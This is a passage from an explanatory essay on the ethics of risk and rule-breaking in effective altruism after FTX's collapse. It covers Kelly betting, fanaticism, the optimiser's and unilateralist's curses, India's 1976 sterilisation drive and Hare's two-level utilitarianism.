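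0.51 × ln(1,001 ÷ 1,000) + 0.49 × ln(999 ÷ 1,000) ≈ +0.00002

For a donor who supplies 500 units, it is

0.51 × ln(1,500 ÷ 1,000) + 0.49 × ln(500 ÷ 1,000) ≈ −0.13

The small donor should take the bet, which is worth nearly its full expected gain even after allowing for risk. The same bet by the large donor is as bad as a certain loss of 12% of the cause's whole budget. The calculation is Kelly's, with the donor's share of the cause's money in place of the fraction staked. A donor who supplies up to 2% of that money can therefore stake their whole contribution at these odds without the cause exceeding the Kelly stake. If the donor supplies more than about 4%, the bet does harm.

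By 2022 Bankman-Fried was far above 4% for the causes he favoured most. The 80,000 Hours podcast had presented his approach as "totally rational", using a choice between a certain $1 billion to donate and a 10% chance of $15 billion. Its host, Rob Wiblin, had said that a donor should "kind of want to just be risk neutral". After the collapse, Wiblin (2022), in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, called that description somewhere between an oversimplification and an error. He estimated that $15 billion would increase funding for such niche causes two- to fivefold, and that the last grant would probably do less than half as much good per dollar as the first, so he would lean towards the certain $1 billion. If the amounts were in millions, he would gamble, because $15 million spread over several years would add less than 1% to the fields he would fund.

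A commenter replied that the gamble was probably still right. He argued that the certain $1 billion would be better only if the value of an extra dollar fell by roughly two thirds or more, and he doubted it would. In global health, the large funder Open Philanthropy had not drastically changed its standard for grants when its funds changed a lot. For work on humanity's long-term future, he suggested that a donor might buy a stake in the chipmaker TSMC, or supply the tens of billions that AI companies such as Anthropic might want. Wiblin answered that a controlling stake in TSMC would tie up more than $200 billion, about a hundred times what anyone had spent on targeted AI alignment work.

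Measured by the logarithm of a cause's total funds, the certain $1 billion is worth 0.065 and the gamble 0.069 if the cause already has $15 billion, so the gamble is narrowly better. If the cause has $3.75 billion, the certain sum is better, by 0.24 to 0.16. The two options are equal when the cause has between $11 billion and $12 billion, which is inside Wiblin's range. The answer depends on which pool of money counts. The commenter put the funds of the whole effective altruism movement at about $60 billion before the crash and $20 billion after it, and the gamble is better at either figure. But a donor who cares mainly about AI safety or pandemics would count a much smaller pool.

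So Bankman-Fried's claim is roughly true of malaria nets and badly wrong for most of what his foundation paid for. Constantin points out that the Future Fund gave money to many small, new organisations. A donor who believed that the billionth dollar did as much good as the first would have had little reason to spread its money around. This evidence is only suggestive, since a new fund might also spread its grants to learn what works.

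Large donors face two further problems. First, 80,000 Hours now warns that donors' fortunes can fall together. In 2022, cryptocurrency and technology shares both fell, and technology shares were the source of wealth for the movement's other main donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Second, a donor who loses everything leaves the people who relied on the money without support, as happened to FTX's grantees. Wiblin argues that this can be worse than if the foundation had never existed.

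Bankman-Fried did not need to be risk-neutral to found FTX. He told Wiblin that he had given the exchange a 20% chance of success and started it because the prize was so large. He presented this as an example of altruistic boldness, but Constantin calls the bet a "no-brainer" for an ordinary selfish founder, because very few startups get anywhere near as large as FTX and Bankman-Fried had little to lose. Risk neutrality made a difference only later, when he was already rich and kept staking everything.

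### Tiny chances of vast value

Diminishing returns are an argument against risk-neutrality about money, but not against Bankman-Fried's claim to Cowen that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about good itself. The stakes in Cowen's game were Earths, and if two Earths really are twice as good as one, taking logarithms of dollars is irrelevant.

Cowen was alluding to the St Petersburg paradox. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the game's expected value is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay $100 to play. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the value of money rises only with its logarithm, which makes the game worth a few dollars to most people. But the logarithm has no upper limit, so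 the paradox returns if the prizes grow fast enough.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead, who ran the FTX Foundation, has studied this problem closely. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then to swap that for a 99.8% chance of a hundred, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance by a tenth of a percent, so refusing any single swap seems absurd. The person accepts 50,000 swaps, is left with less than one chance in 10²¹ of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

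The paper proves that any theory of how to value gambles has at least one of three unwelcome features. It may be reckless, giving up any certain good for a minute chance of something vast enough. It may be timid, sometimes refusing a gain, however large, to avoid a tiny extra risk. Or it may deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Expected value is reckless if goodness has no upper limit and timid if it has one.

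If the total good in the world has a limit, the value of adding more depends on how near the world already is to that limit. Someone deciding whether to take a gamble today would have to know how many happy lives there were in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) uses this objection, adapted from Derek Parfit, to defend the reckless answer. In his main example, spending $2,000 on bednets will certainly save one life, while spending it on speculative physics has a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson's intuition is against funding the physics, but he argues that the alternatives are worse. He also distrusts intuitions about small chances, citing research in which jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million.

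Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, is not persuaded by Wilkinson's argument or by a related one from Beckstead and Thomas, because the general principles behind them conflict with fanaticism itself.

Other philosophers would ignore very small probabilities, but this gives them conflicting answers in Cowen's game. Each round has a 51% chance of going well, so if they consider one round at a time, they have nothing to ignore and keep playing. If they consider a plan of a hundred rounds, the chance of surviving is so small that they ignore it and refuse to begin.

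The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects risk neutrality at an earlier point. In her risk-weighted theory, a rational person may care about how a gamble's outcomes are spread as well as about their average. Such a person starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a weight r(p) that can be smaller than its probability p. Someone whose weight is p² would value one round of Cowen's game at

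0 + 0.51² × 2 ≈ 0.52 Earths

This is worse than the one Earth they already have, and they would need at least a 71% chance of doubling it to play. The theory makes it reasonable to refuse Cowen's game from the first round, but it doesn't rule out accepting the devil's offer, because a large enough prize can make up for any weight above zero.

There is a good argument against this sort of caution when other people's lives are at stake. Suppose a rescuer can either save one of two trapped people, chosen by a fair coin toss, or make a riskier attempt with a 51% chance of saving both and a 49% chance of saving neither. The riskier attempt raises each person's chance of living from 50% to 51%, so a rescuer who refuses it out of caution makes things worse for both of them. The economist John Harsanyi used similar reasoning in a general defence of utilitarianism.

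It does not help Bankman-Fried defend playing Cowen's game, though. The people who gain from a win would live on the second Earth and would not otherwise exist. Everyone on this Earth goes from certain survival to a 51% chance of surviving, or 0.12% if he plays ten times.

### Other people's money

FTX's customers, like the people on the first Earth, bore the losses of bets meant to benefit others, and nobody had asked for their consent.

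Bankman-Fried's public calculations left out the harm that bets can do, and Wiblin regrets not asking him about it in their interview. Kelly's rule also assumes that a gambler who runs out of money has to stop, but Alameda could keep betting by drawing on FTX's customer deposits.

At the sentencing, Bankman-Fried's lawyer said that he made decisions "with math in his head" rather than malice in his heart. The prosecutor replied that if he "thought the mathematics would justify it, he would do it again", as Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024) reports. Judge Kaplan thought Bankman-Fried's calculations had included the risk of getting caught, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), but that was a risk to Bankman-Fried rather than to his customers.

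Adding the customers' losses would improve the calculation, but if it counts only dollars it can still favour taking their money. An exchange that stakes $100 of deposits on a 51% chance of doubling it, and otherwise losing it, has an expected total of $102. The result changes if the calculation accounts for what the money was for. Bankman-Fried accepted that people should be cautious with money they mean to live on, and argued for risk neutrality only with donations. Many FTX customers had deposited their savings, so by his own reasoning he should not have been risk-neutral with that money.

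Even a calculation that accounted for the risk of ruin would leave out consent. Venture capital funds also make long-shot bets with other people's money, and most of those bets fail. Their investors know this, decide how much they can afford to lose, and collect most of the winnings. An FTX customer who wanted such risks could have put 2% of her savings into startups, but FTX staked her deposit without telling her.

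## How impact estimates go wrong

Cowen told Bankman-Fried the odds of his double-or-nothing game, but founders and donors have to estimate their own odds of success. Money and status can bias those estimates. Even without such bias, sincere, careful people make errors that tend to favour risky projects.

### The option that looks best

Suppose a donor compares ten projects whose true values vary around zero with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 1. The donor's estimates are right on average but rough, with a spread of error of 2. Squared spreads add, so the estimates have a spread of √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 spreads above the middle:

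Estimated value of the best-looking project: 1.54 × 2.24 ≈ 3.4

Its true value, on average: 3.4 × 0.2 ≈ 0.7

The figure is 0.2 because real differences between projects account for one fifth of the variance in the estimates (1² out of 1² + 2²), and error accounts for the rest. The top project is probably somewhat better than average, but it ranks first mostly because the donor overestimated it.

The decision analysts Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that it does not depend on bell curves. The donor chooses the project with the highest estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the truly best project's. The chosen project's true value is no higher than the truly best project's. The donor therefore overestimates the chosen project by at least as much as the truly best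 one. If the estimates are unbiased, the error for the truly best project averages zero, so the donor overestimates the chosen project by zero or more on average.

The curse weakens as the options' true values get further apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) considered three options whose true values are spaced one standard deviation of the estimation error apart. The donor picks the best one 73% of the time, but still overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 standard deviations on average, rather than the 0.22 originally printed.

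The statistician Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes estimates too optimistic without necessarily making choices worse. The donor with ten projects should still choose the top one, because its true value averages 0.7, while a random pick averages zero. The optimism becomes a problem when someone weighs the estimate against a known harm. If the top project would also do harm worth 2, it appears to come out ahead by 1.4 (3.4 − 2), but on average it loses 1.3 (0.7 − 2). A founder who accepts a definite wrong for an estimated benefit is making this comparison.

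The curse also distorts choices when some estimates are rougher than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities whose true effects all came from the same distribution. The errors in the estimates had half the spread of the true effects for the 15 charities titotal called grounded, and twice the spread of the true effects for the 15 speculative ones. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time, usually wrongly. A donor who ignored the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the highest estimate.

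Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected before studying the project:

Corrected value = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior expectation

α = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

In the ten-project example, α is 1 ÷ (1 + 2²) = 0.2 and the prior expectation is zero, so an estimate of 3.4 shrinks to 0.7. In titotal's simulation, α is 0.8 for grounded charities and 0.2 for speculative ones, so a speculative charity has to look four times as good as a grounded one to rank equally. With this correction, the donor chose a grounded charity 90% of the time and saved more lives than with any of the simpler rules.

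The formula doesn't necessarily discount long shots more heavily, because α depends on the ratio of the two spreads. If estimates of research projects are four times as rough as estimates of malaria nets, but the true value of research also varies four times as much, both deserve the same discount. Defenders of ambitious projects can argue that research and entrepreneurship fit this pattern, since a few successes account for so much of the good they do.

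Nobody observes the spread of true values, and Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities in the formula are supposed to come from. An organisation that runs many similar experiments can estimate them from its own results, but someone founding one company has no such record. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a method that makes these estimates from many experiments and discounts each experiment by a different amount.

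GiveWell, which ranks charities by cost-effectiveness, makes no explicit correction for the curse, partly because of these difficulties. But it multiplies the measured benefit of deworming children by 0.13, because most of the evidence comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. It also argues that its scrutiny of the top charities already removes much of the error. Titotal isn't fully convinced, because an intervention that remains much more uncertain after equal scrutiny still has an advantage in the ranking.

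In a comment on *The best cause will disappoint you*, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) wrote that the optimiser's curse is probably a problem for his organisation too, and gave this as one reason for dividing money among several views of what matters most. Another commenter called the curse a minor problem because causes differ so widely in expected impact. That would be right if the differences were real, but people see only estimates, and rough estimates would vary widely even if all the causes were equally good.

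Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, warned about this in 2011, in a post that one of the commenters quoted. He argued that people who multiply guesses to get an expected value seldom discount the result enough, even when they think they are being conservative. He later recommended looking at a decision from several perspectives and limiting the influence of the least reliable ones. A weak argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another would then count no more than a weak argument that it is ten times better. Another commenter objected that this differs from averaging several models, which good forecasters do. Someone who averages the models and then maximises expected value will still follow whichever model has the most extreme numbers.

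### The most optimistic judge

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a livestock farmer, had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia. He reportedly thought that a few could do little harm and would provide some hunting. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. Austin's rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the story to introduce a problem that arises when any one of several people can act for all of them. Each person sincerely estimates the act's value to everyone, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true value is V and there are N people with independent errors, the chance that somebody acts is

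P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

where F(x) is the probability that an error is below x. Take an act worth −1, and judges whose errors have a spread of 1. A single judge approves only if their error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. But the chance that at least one of ten approves is

1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 82%

With twenty judges it is 97%. None of them is selfish or biased, but the one who makes the largest error in the act's favour always decides. This is called the unilateralist's curse.

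People looking for impact face this problem more often than most, because they look for neglected opportunities. An opportunity may be neglected because nobody has noticed it, or because everyone who considered it thought it was a bad idea.

Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. People who could act can share their evidence first, though this may be slow, or dangerous when the evidence is itself the hazard, as with a recipe for a virus. Someone who cannot consult the others can assume their own estimate is the most favourable and lower it accordingly, as sensible bidders at an auction bid less than they think an item is worth. In the paper's model, where true values and errors both have a spread of 1, a person should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54 when one other person could act, and 1 when three others could.

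The third approach is to keep one's own opinion but leave the decision to the group, which the authors sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought." The group might rely on existing laws or take a vote, and the authors suggest that a vote might include everyone the act would affect, rather than only those able to carry it out. In the example of the ten judges, a majority would approve the harmful act only about 0.2% of the time. American microbiologists left a decision to the group in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its dangers. They resumed under guidelines agreed at the Asilomar conference the next year.

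One objection to deferring to others is that it also blocks good acts. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, lists people who did good by acting alone, including Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who told his colleagues to wash their hands. The post argues that fear of punishment and the wish to fit in already hold most people back, and that a principle of conformity would only hold them back further.

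Bostrom and colleagues partly concede this. They grant that Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, if he had imagined a vote among everyone with access to them. They reply that a vote including outsiders might have come out differently, and that people may remember lone heroes better than lone blunderers. They also accept that the curse may have done good on balance in the past, by offsetting people's tendency to defer too much.

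In the model, majority voting rarely blocks a good act when errors are independent. A majority of the ten judges would approve an act worth +1 about 99% of the time. But suppose all ten share a prejudice that makes a new idea look worse by 2 than it is. An act worth +1 then looks to each of them like an act worth −1, so the majority approves it 0.2% of the time, while at least one judge approves it 82% of the time. In that case the lone actor is usually right, and Semmelweis was arguably in this position. Whether to defer therefore depends on whether the others disagree for separate reasons or because they share a prejudice.

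How much the unilateralist's curse matters also depends on what happens after a mistake. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics but argues that institutions already catch many of the errors. He says a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to detect the danger. He also says entrepreneurs should pursue ideas that most people think worthless, since society gains from the few that work and the others mostly just fail. Armstrong would apply the curse where such protections are missing, mostly in cases of rare catastrophes, weak regulation and new technology. His example of weak regulation is leaded petrol, which no government in the 1920s was equipped to stop. He thought future AI would have all three features.

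Armstrong's defence of entrepreneurs does not apply well to FTX. Ellison had warned against the $3 billion of startup loans, but Bankman-Fried could act on his own more optimistic estimate, and no board or regulator was there to stop a bad bet from putting customers' deposits at risk.

### Maximising the wrong thing

An estimate can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. Karnofsky (2022) makes this argument in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, published two months before FTX collapsed, while he was helping to run Open Philanthropy. Maximising something means putting everything else aside for it, which he calls "a terrible idea unless you're really sure you have the right X." Effective altruists want to do the most good, but they are not sure what good is. They cannot define it precisely or measure it reliably, and they disagree about it among themselves. Some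 think a future with more people in it is better, and others think almost the opposite.

A small example shows why the danger comes from going to extremes. Suppose a charity divides 100 hours between two equally important kinds of work, and can measure the results of only one. Each kind produces 10 times the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hours do the most good:

| Hours on measured work | Hours on unmeasured work | Total good |
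|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 141 |
| 60 | 40 | 141 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

Slightly favouring the measured work barely reduces the charity's total impact, but maximising the measured work reduces the total by 29%, even though the charity's reports would show the best results in its history.

Karnofsky mainly worries about what a maximiser neglects. If someone's best guess at what to maximise is something like utilitarianism, it is unclear whether they should keep promises, or be honest when exaggeration would raise more money. If 80% of a community concluded that the theory supports honesty and 20% that it does not, he thinks the community would be unusually dishonest and the rest would then benefit less from being honest. A strict maximiser would probably also be a bad friend, because helping a friend move house rarely has a high estimated impact.

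He thought that most effective altruists avoided these problems because they were reasonable people who acted more moderately than they wrote. They took jobs at organisations with unusual goals but ordinary methods, gave away more than most people do, and otherwise lived normally. He advised them to keep adding pluralism (caring about several things without reducing them to one) and moderation, because the core ideas alone would not supply either.

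### India's sterilisation drive

Governments have pursued single numbers on a much larger scale. In June 1975 the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency and suspended civil liberties. Her government then made family planning a priority. Drawing on the archive of the commission that later investigated the Emergency, Williams argues in *Storming the Citadels of Poverty* that officials intended the policy as a technocratic fix for poverty. They believed that quotas would produce sterilisations, that sterilisations would slow population growth, and that slower population growth would make India richer. As a result, a district officer's job was to deliver a certain number of operations.

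Singh and Vincent (2026) describe the sterilisation campaign's methods in *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence*. The central government gave states quotas and tied aid to their performance. States could withhold pay and promotion from employees, including teachers, until they were sterilised or met their quota for getting other people sterilised. Families needed sterilisation certificates to get housing, irrigation, ration cards and public health care. Officials who met their targets received gold medals. Police sometimes used force. Doctors mostly operated on men, because a vasectomy is quicker than sterilising a woman.

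The drive succeeded when judged by its target. The official goal for 1976–77 was 4.3 million sterilisations, according to The Luminary, a postgraduate journal at Lancaster University. Doctors performed 8.3 million, including 1.7 million in September 1976. The investigating commission recorded that 548 of the men were unmarried, and that nearly 2,000 men died after botched operations.

Yet Singh and Vincent found no evidence that the drive reduced fertility. They compared districts where sterilisation rose most sharply with other districts, before and after 1976. One likely reason is that the quota was for operations, not births prevented. Sterilising an old man, or a father who wanted no more children, counted as much as any other operation.

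The same comparison suggests that the drive increased violent crime. Murders rose 17% in the high-coercion districts relative to the others, and the difference lasted for decades. Reported rapes rose 33%, although victims may have become more willing to report them. The districts were not chosen at random, so something else may explain part of the gap, but crime in the two groups had followed similar trends before the drive.

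The drive also harmed the family planning programme. Gulhati wrote in *India's Population Policy*, a World Bank working paper, that the programme had suffered a major setback and would need time before trying anything new. Voters removed Gandhi in March 1977, and Malkin reported in *The Issue that Inflamed India*, for *Time* magazine, that sterilisation had contributed more to her defeat than any other issue.

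All this fits Karnofsky's warning, but impact reasoning was not the only cause. Sanjay Gandhi, the prime minister's son, was the drive's main champion. The historian Ramachandra Guha, quoted in Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations*, suggests that Gandhi chose family planning because, unlike his other causes, such as planting trees, it could make his name as a leader. Officials could withhold food and wages on this scale only because the government had jailed the opposition and censored the press during the Emergency.

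Later events in India help to separate the effects of the targets from those of the dictatorship. Human Rights Watch (2012) reported that health workers in Gujarat still had sterilisation targets, and that superiors threatened workers who missed them with pay cuts or dismissal. One worker said her superiors had asked her to falsify records. So targets led to pressure and false reporting in a democracy too, but nothing like the events of 1976 happened again. The Indian case is strong evidence about numerical targets backed by threats, but weaker evidence about altruists who merely try to maximise good.

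### The case for calculating better

A defender of expected-value reasoning can accept almost all of this. Smith and Winkler's correction is an expected-value calculation that accounts for how unreliable the estimate is. The higher threshold for acting alone also maximises expected value. A planner in Delhi who had counted births, deaths and public anger would have had good reason to stop the drive. On this view, the remedy is to calculate better, and someone who maximises correctly will usually be honest, moderate and trusted.

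Karnofsky considers this reply in his essay and agrees that dishonesty and fanaticism would probably be bad for most goals effective altruists might choose. But he doubts that anyone can prove it convincingly enough to persuade a whole community, and an unpersuaded minority can do great damage. So spreading the goal of maximising something can be bad for that thing. He also thinks honesty is good in itself, and would distrust an argument against it even if the reasoning looked sound.

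The first commenter on the essay thought it had the danger backwards, because people already moderate themselves: they want to be liked, to live normal lives and to avoid embarrassing their friends. If so, another warning against maximising may discourage useful ambition more than it restrains the few fanatics. The disagreement over lone actors is the same, and the answer probably varies from person to person. Most people could safely be more ambitious, but those who control billions of dollars have already shown that caution doesn't hold them back.

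Calculating better also requires people to judge their own reliability. If the donor with ten projects believes the spread of error is 0.5 when it is really 2, α comes out at 0.8, and the corrected value of the top project is about 2.8 instead of 0.7. The people who most need to correct their estimates will therefore correct them least. India's planners had a similar problem, since their figures came from officials who could lose their pay over a low number. Settled rules help because they don't depend on a fresh estimate each time. It also helps to give someone outside the project the power to stop it.

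## Moral rules and the consequentialist reply

In June 2022 Alameda's lenders wanted their money back, and the cash available to Alameda belonged to FTX's customers. Bankman-Fried used it to repay the lenders. Almost every moral theory condemns this, but the theories differ on why it was wrong and on what, if anything, would have made it right.

In defence of consequentialism, a contributor to Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) asked why anyone should judge a moral theory by people who fail to live up to it. Taking the deposits had terrible consequences that Bankman-Fried could have foreseen, so he acted badly by consequentialist standards too.

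This defence works for consequentialism as a theory of what makes acts right. But prudent consequentialists also predict that someone who ultimately cares only about outcomes will still keep the rules when breaking them looks profitable. FTX is one piece of evidence about that prediction. By Ellison's account, Bankman-Fried knew the utilitarian arguments for keeping rules and rejected them, so it matters how good those arguments are.

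### Hare's two levels

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare worked out in detail how a utilitarian can take rules seriously. In a 1976 essay, reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he imagines a parent who always knows which act would do the most good and has to decide how to bring up ordinary children. The parent would implant simple principles so deeply that the children could not break one "without the greatest repugnance". If the children were taught to work out the best act each time instead, they would lack the time and the information, and they would deceive themselves when they stood to gain.

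Hare called everyday thinking with such principles level 1, and leisurely reasoning about consequences level 2. People need level 2 to choose which principles to teach and to settle conflicts between them. They also need it in rare cases that are so unusual that the principles may not fit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* distinguishes two kinds of utility that matter in choosing moral principles. A rule's observance utility is the good that comes of people doing what it requires, while its acceptance utility is the good that comes of people trying to live by it. A rule that permits adultery only when a marriage is already breaking up might have a higher observance utility than a complete ban but a lower acceptance utility, because would-be seducers will decide that the marriage in question is breaking up.

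The same thing can happen with deposits. Suppose 100 managers hold customers' money and each runs into a crisis. In five cases borrowing the money would do good worth 10, and in the other 95 it would do harm worth 10. If everyone perfectly observed the rule "borrow only when it does more good", the result would be +50. But if one in five of the other 95 managers wrongly decides that his case qualifies, 19 of them do harm:

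5 × 10 − 19 × 10 = −140

A flat ban produces zero, which is better. The flexible rule does better only if fewer than one in 19 of the managers who should refrain fool themselves.

The weak point is Hare's allowance for unusual cases, since a manager in a crisis will nearly always think his case is unusual. Hare tried to limit this by reserving level-2 thinking for "a cool hour", when people have time to investigate and no temptation to plead their own cause. Those conditions did not hold at Alameda in June 2022.

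### Minds that cannot be trusted

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI, made a related argument in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, an October 2008 blog post. He writes that revolutionaries start out sincerely believing they are more righteous than the current rulers, but end up abusing power in the same way. Yudkowsky suggests that evolution produced this pattern, because people who felt a selfless urge to take charge and then used their power selfishly left more descendants. He concludes that humans run on "corrupted hardware", so a person's sense that seizing power would be noble is poor evidence that it would be.

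His remedy is an oddly worded rule. People should not cheat their way into power even if doing so would help their tribe, and the reason to obey is the tribe's own good. He deliberately chose "would" over "seems to", because people told to distrust what merely seems beneficial will answer that in their own case it really is.

Yudkowsky also considers philosophers' standard counterexample, in which pushing one person in front of a train is certain to save five. One possible reply is that no human can be that certain. He thinks this reply is a dodge, because any legal system has to accept jailing some innocent people to jail the guilty. But he still follows the rule himself, and says he does not go around "stealing from banks" to fund altruistic projects.

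Yudkowsky calls this consequentialism one level up. Humans who reason that the end justifies the means get awful results, so they should not reason that way. The rule therefore applies only to humans. He would not impose it on an AI that made well-calibrated estimates, and he thought a well-designed AI would not develop the tendency to be corrupted by power, which he considers a specific biological adaptation.

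The evolutionary story is speculative, but the argument works equally well if people's bias in their own favour has some other cause. A practical difficulty is that somebody has to identify the warped behaviour before writing a rule against it. "Do not seize power" and "do not murder" are easy to write, but it is less obvious that a manager who draws on a credit line for a few weeks has broken such a rule.

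### What effective altruists had written

Effective altruists had published versions of these arguments long before FTX collapsed. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours together, wrote the first version of its article *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which appeared in 2017. Their default advice is not to take a job that directly causes significant harm, even for the greater good, and not to do anything in any job that seems very wrong by common sense. They count a doctor's honest mistake as a permissible harm and a banker's fraud as an impermissible one.

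Most of their reasons would also persuade a strict consequentialist. They point out that people tend to be over-optimistic about large benefits, and that wrongdoing damages the reputation of a person's whole movement and gradually damages the person's character. They say that people who believed they were "breaking a few eggs" for the greater good have a terrible track record, and they advise extra caution to anyone who stands to gain money, influence or status from the harm.

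They also estimate, from their impression of the philosophical literature, that many people would permit a rights violation if the benefits were about 100 times the harms. People with more consequentialist views might accept 10 times, while those with less consequentialist views might require more than 1,000. These ratios assume that the size of the benefits is certain, so someone who is guessing at it should require a higher ratio.

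After the collapse, MacAskill posted *A personal statement on FTX* (2022). If the reports of fraud were true, he wrote, those involved had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He pointed readers to sections of his book *What We Owe the Future*, to Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, and to Karnofsky's essay on the perils of maximising. He warned, "If you think that you're the exception, you're duping yourself." He also admitted that he had probably been wrong to regard worries about harmful misuse of the movement's ideas as speculative.

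The philosopher Schliesser (2022), in *A rant on FTX, William MacAskill, and Utilitarianism*, thought this missed the point. In his view, MacAskill had framed the problem as Bankman-Fried's integrity "and not the underlying tool", and so would learn nothing serious from the affair. Schliesser complained that utilitarians hold no systematic post-mortems when their theory is implicated in a disaster, and therefore never find out when it is likely to make someone a danger to innocent people. He did not claim that utilitarianism had caused the fraud.

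Other critics, some of them inside the movement, said that members talk boldly about doing the most good but tend to retreat when somebody points out what that implies. Members then answer that only a naive consequentialist would act that way, and that nobody is one. The Daily Nous contributor made a milder complaint, granting that effective altruism leaves room for moral constraints in principle but saying it is close to utilitarianism in practice.

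The prudent version was published before November 2022, which counts against the crude charge that it was invented then to get out of trouble. But publishing a warning does not ensure that people apply it. 80,000 Hours had warned against harmful jobs for years by the time its podcast presented Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk as rational. Few people seem to have connected the warnings about harm with the enthusiasm for risk.

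### Very high stakes

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell gave a detailed utilitarian reply in *Naive vs Prudent Utilitarianism*, posted the same month. He compares the prudent utilitarian to a skilled archer on a windy day, who aims to one side of the target to allow for the wind, while a naive archer aims straight at it and misses. Similarly, a utilitarian who refuses to steal is still trying to bring about the best outcome.

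Chappell borrows a list of problems with case-by-case calculation from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. People usually lack the time to calculate and the information they would need. Their own interests distort their judgment, and even when they see the right answer they may be too weak to act on it. Others will also cite a justified exception as a precedent for unjustified ones. Chappell concludes that violating people's rights is "practically guaranteed to have negative expected value". A rough calculation that favours theft does not give the theft's expected value, because a proper estimate has to include how often such calculations go wrong.

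He adds that most people who think they are the rare exception are mistaken. Among the 100 managers above, 24 would decide to borrow, and 19 of those 24 would be wrong. A manager who decided to borrow and knew this would put his chance of being right at about one in five.

Even at one in five, borrowing does more good than harm on average if the good done by a manager who is right is more than 3.8 times the harm done by one who is wrong (19 ÷ 5). A critic in the comments under Chappell's post argued that the gain could be far larger, citing a paper by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill. The critic read the paper as implying that $100 given to AI safety could be worth a trillion lives, and said that if so, they would steal too. At that rate, the roughly $8 billion that FTX's customers lost would be worth 80 million trillion lives if given to AI safety, and no harm to the customers could outweigh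 that.

Chappell answered that high stakes make prudence more important, and that in the real world stealing does not increase funding for a cause. He described the opposite view as a "stupid criminal fantasy". The harm from a crime can also grow with the stakes, which strengthens his argument. If a fraud committed for AI safety discredits AI safety, then anyone who doubles their estimate of the cause's importance must double their estimates of both the benefit and the damage, so the ratio between them stays the same.

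But that holds only if people find out. The Prindle Institute article observed that if rule-breaking is wrong because of how others will react to it, a person can easily convince himself that a secret violation isn't so bad. On this reasoning, Bankman-Fried's fault was ineptness. The critic asked Chappell to do the calculation for a thief who was very likely to get away with it. Chappell refused, because relying on such calculations was the mistake he had been describing.

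The refusal is consistent, but it means his confidence rests on the general record of people who broke rules for a cause. That record is a good guide to similar cases, including FTX, but it cannot show that theft would be wrong however high the stakes. Chappell accepts this and allows for exceptions such as a ticking bomb. He points out that moderate believers in moral constraints allow for them too.

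### Can someone believe both levels at once?

Mackie and Bernard Williams, Hare's most persistent critic, doubted that a person could hold both levels of thinking in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a mere rule of thumb as "a paper shield against temptation", and Hare wanted principles stronger than that. But a person who has absorbed both levels knows, when tempted, that the principle is absolute only in form, and that the theory behind it endorses no absolute principle except the principle of utility.

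Hare replied that a commander in battle can think at once about tactical details, the overall aim of victory and the principles of war he learned in training. This fairly describes how people use rules of thumb, which a commander drops as soon as they stop helping. It is less convincing as an account of the repugnance that Hare wanted children to feel. Williams argued that such reactions are a way of seeing a situation. Somebody who sees theft as out of the question cannot also see this reaction as a device for producing the best results.

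Ellison's testimony suggests a different kind of failure. Her dread over the customers' money shows that she still felt the compunction Hare describes, but it no longer affected what she did.

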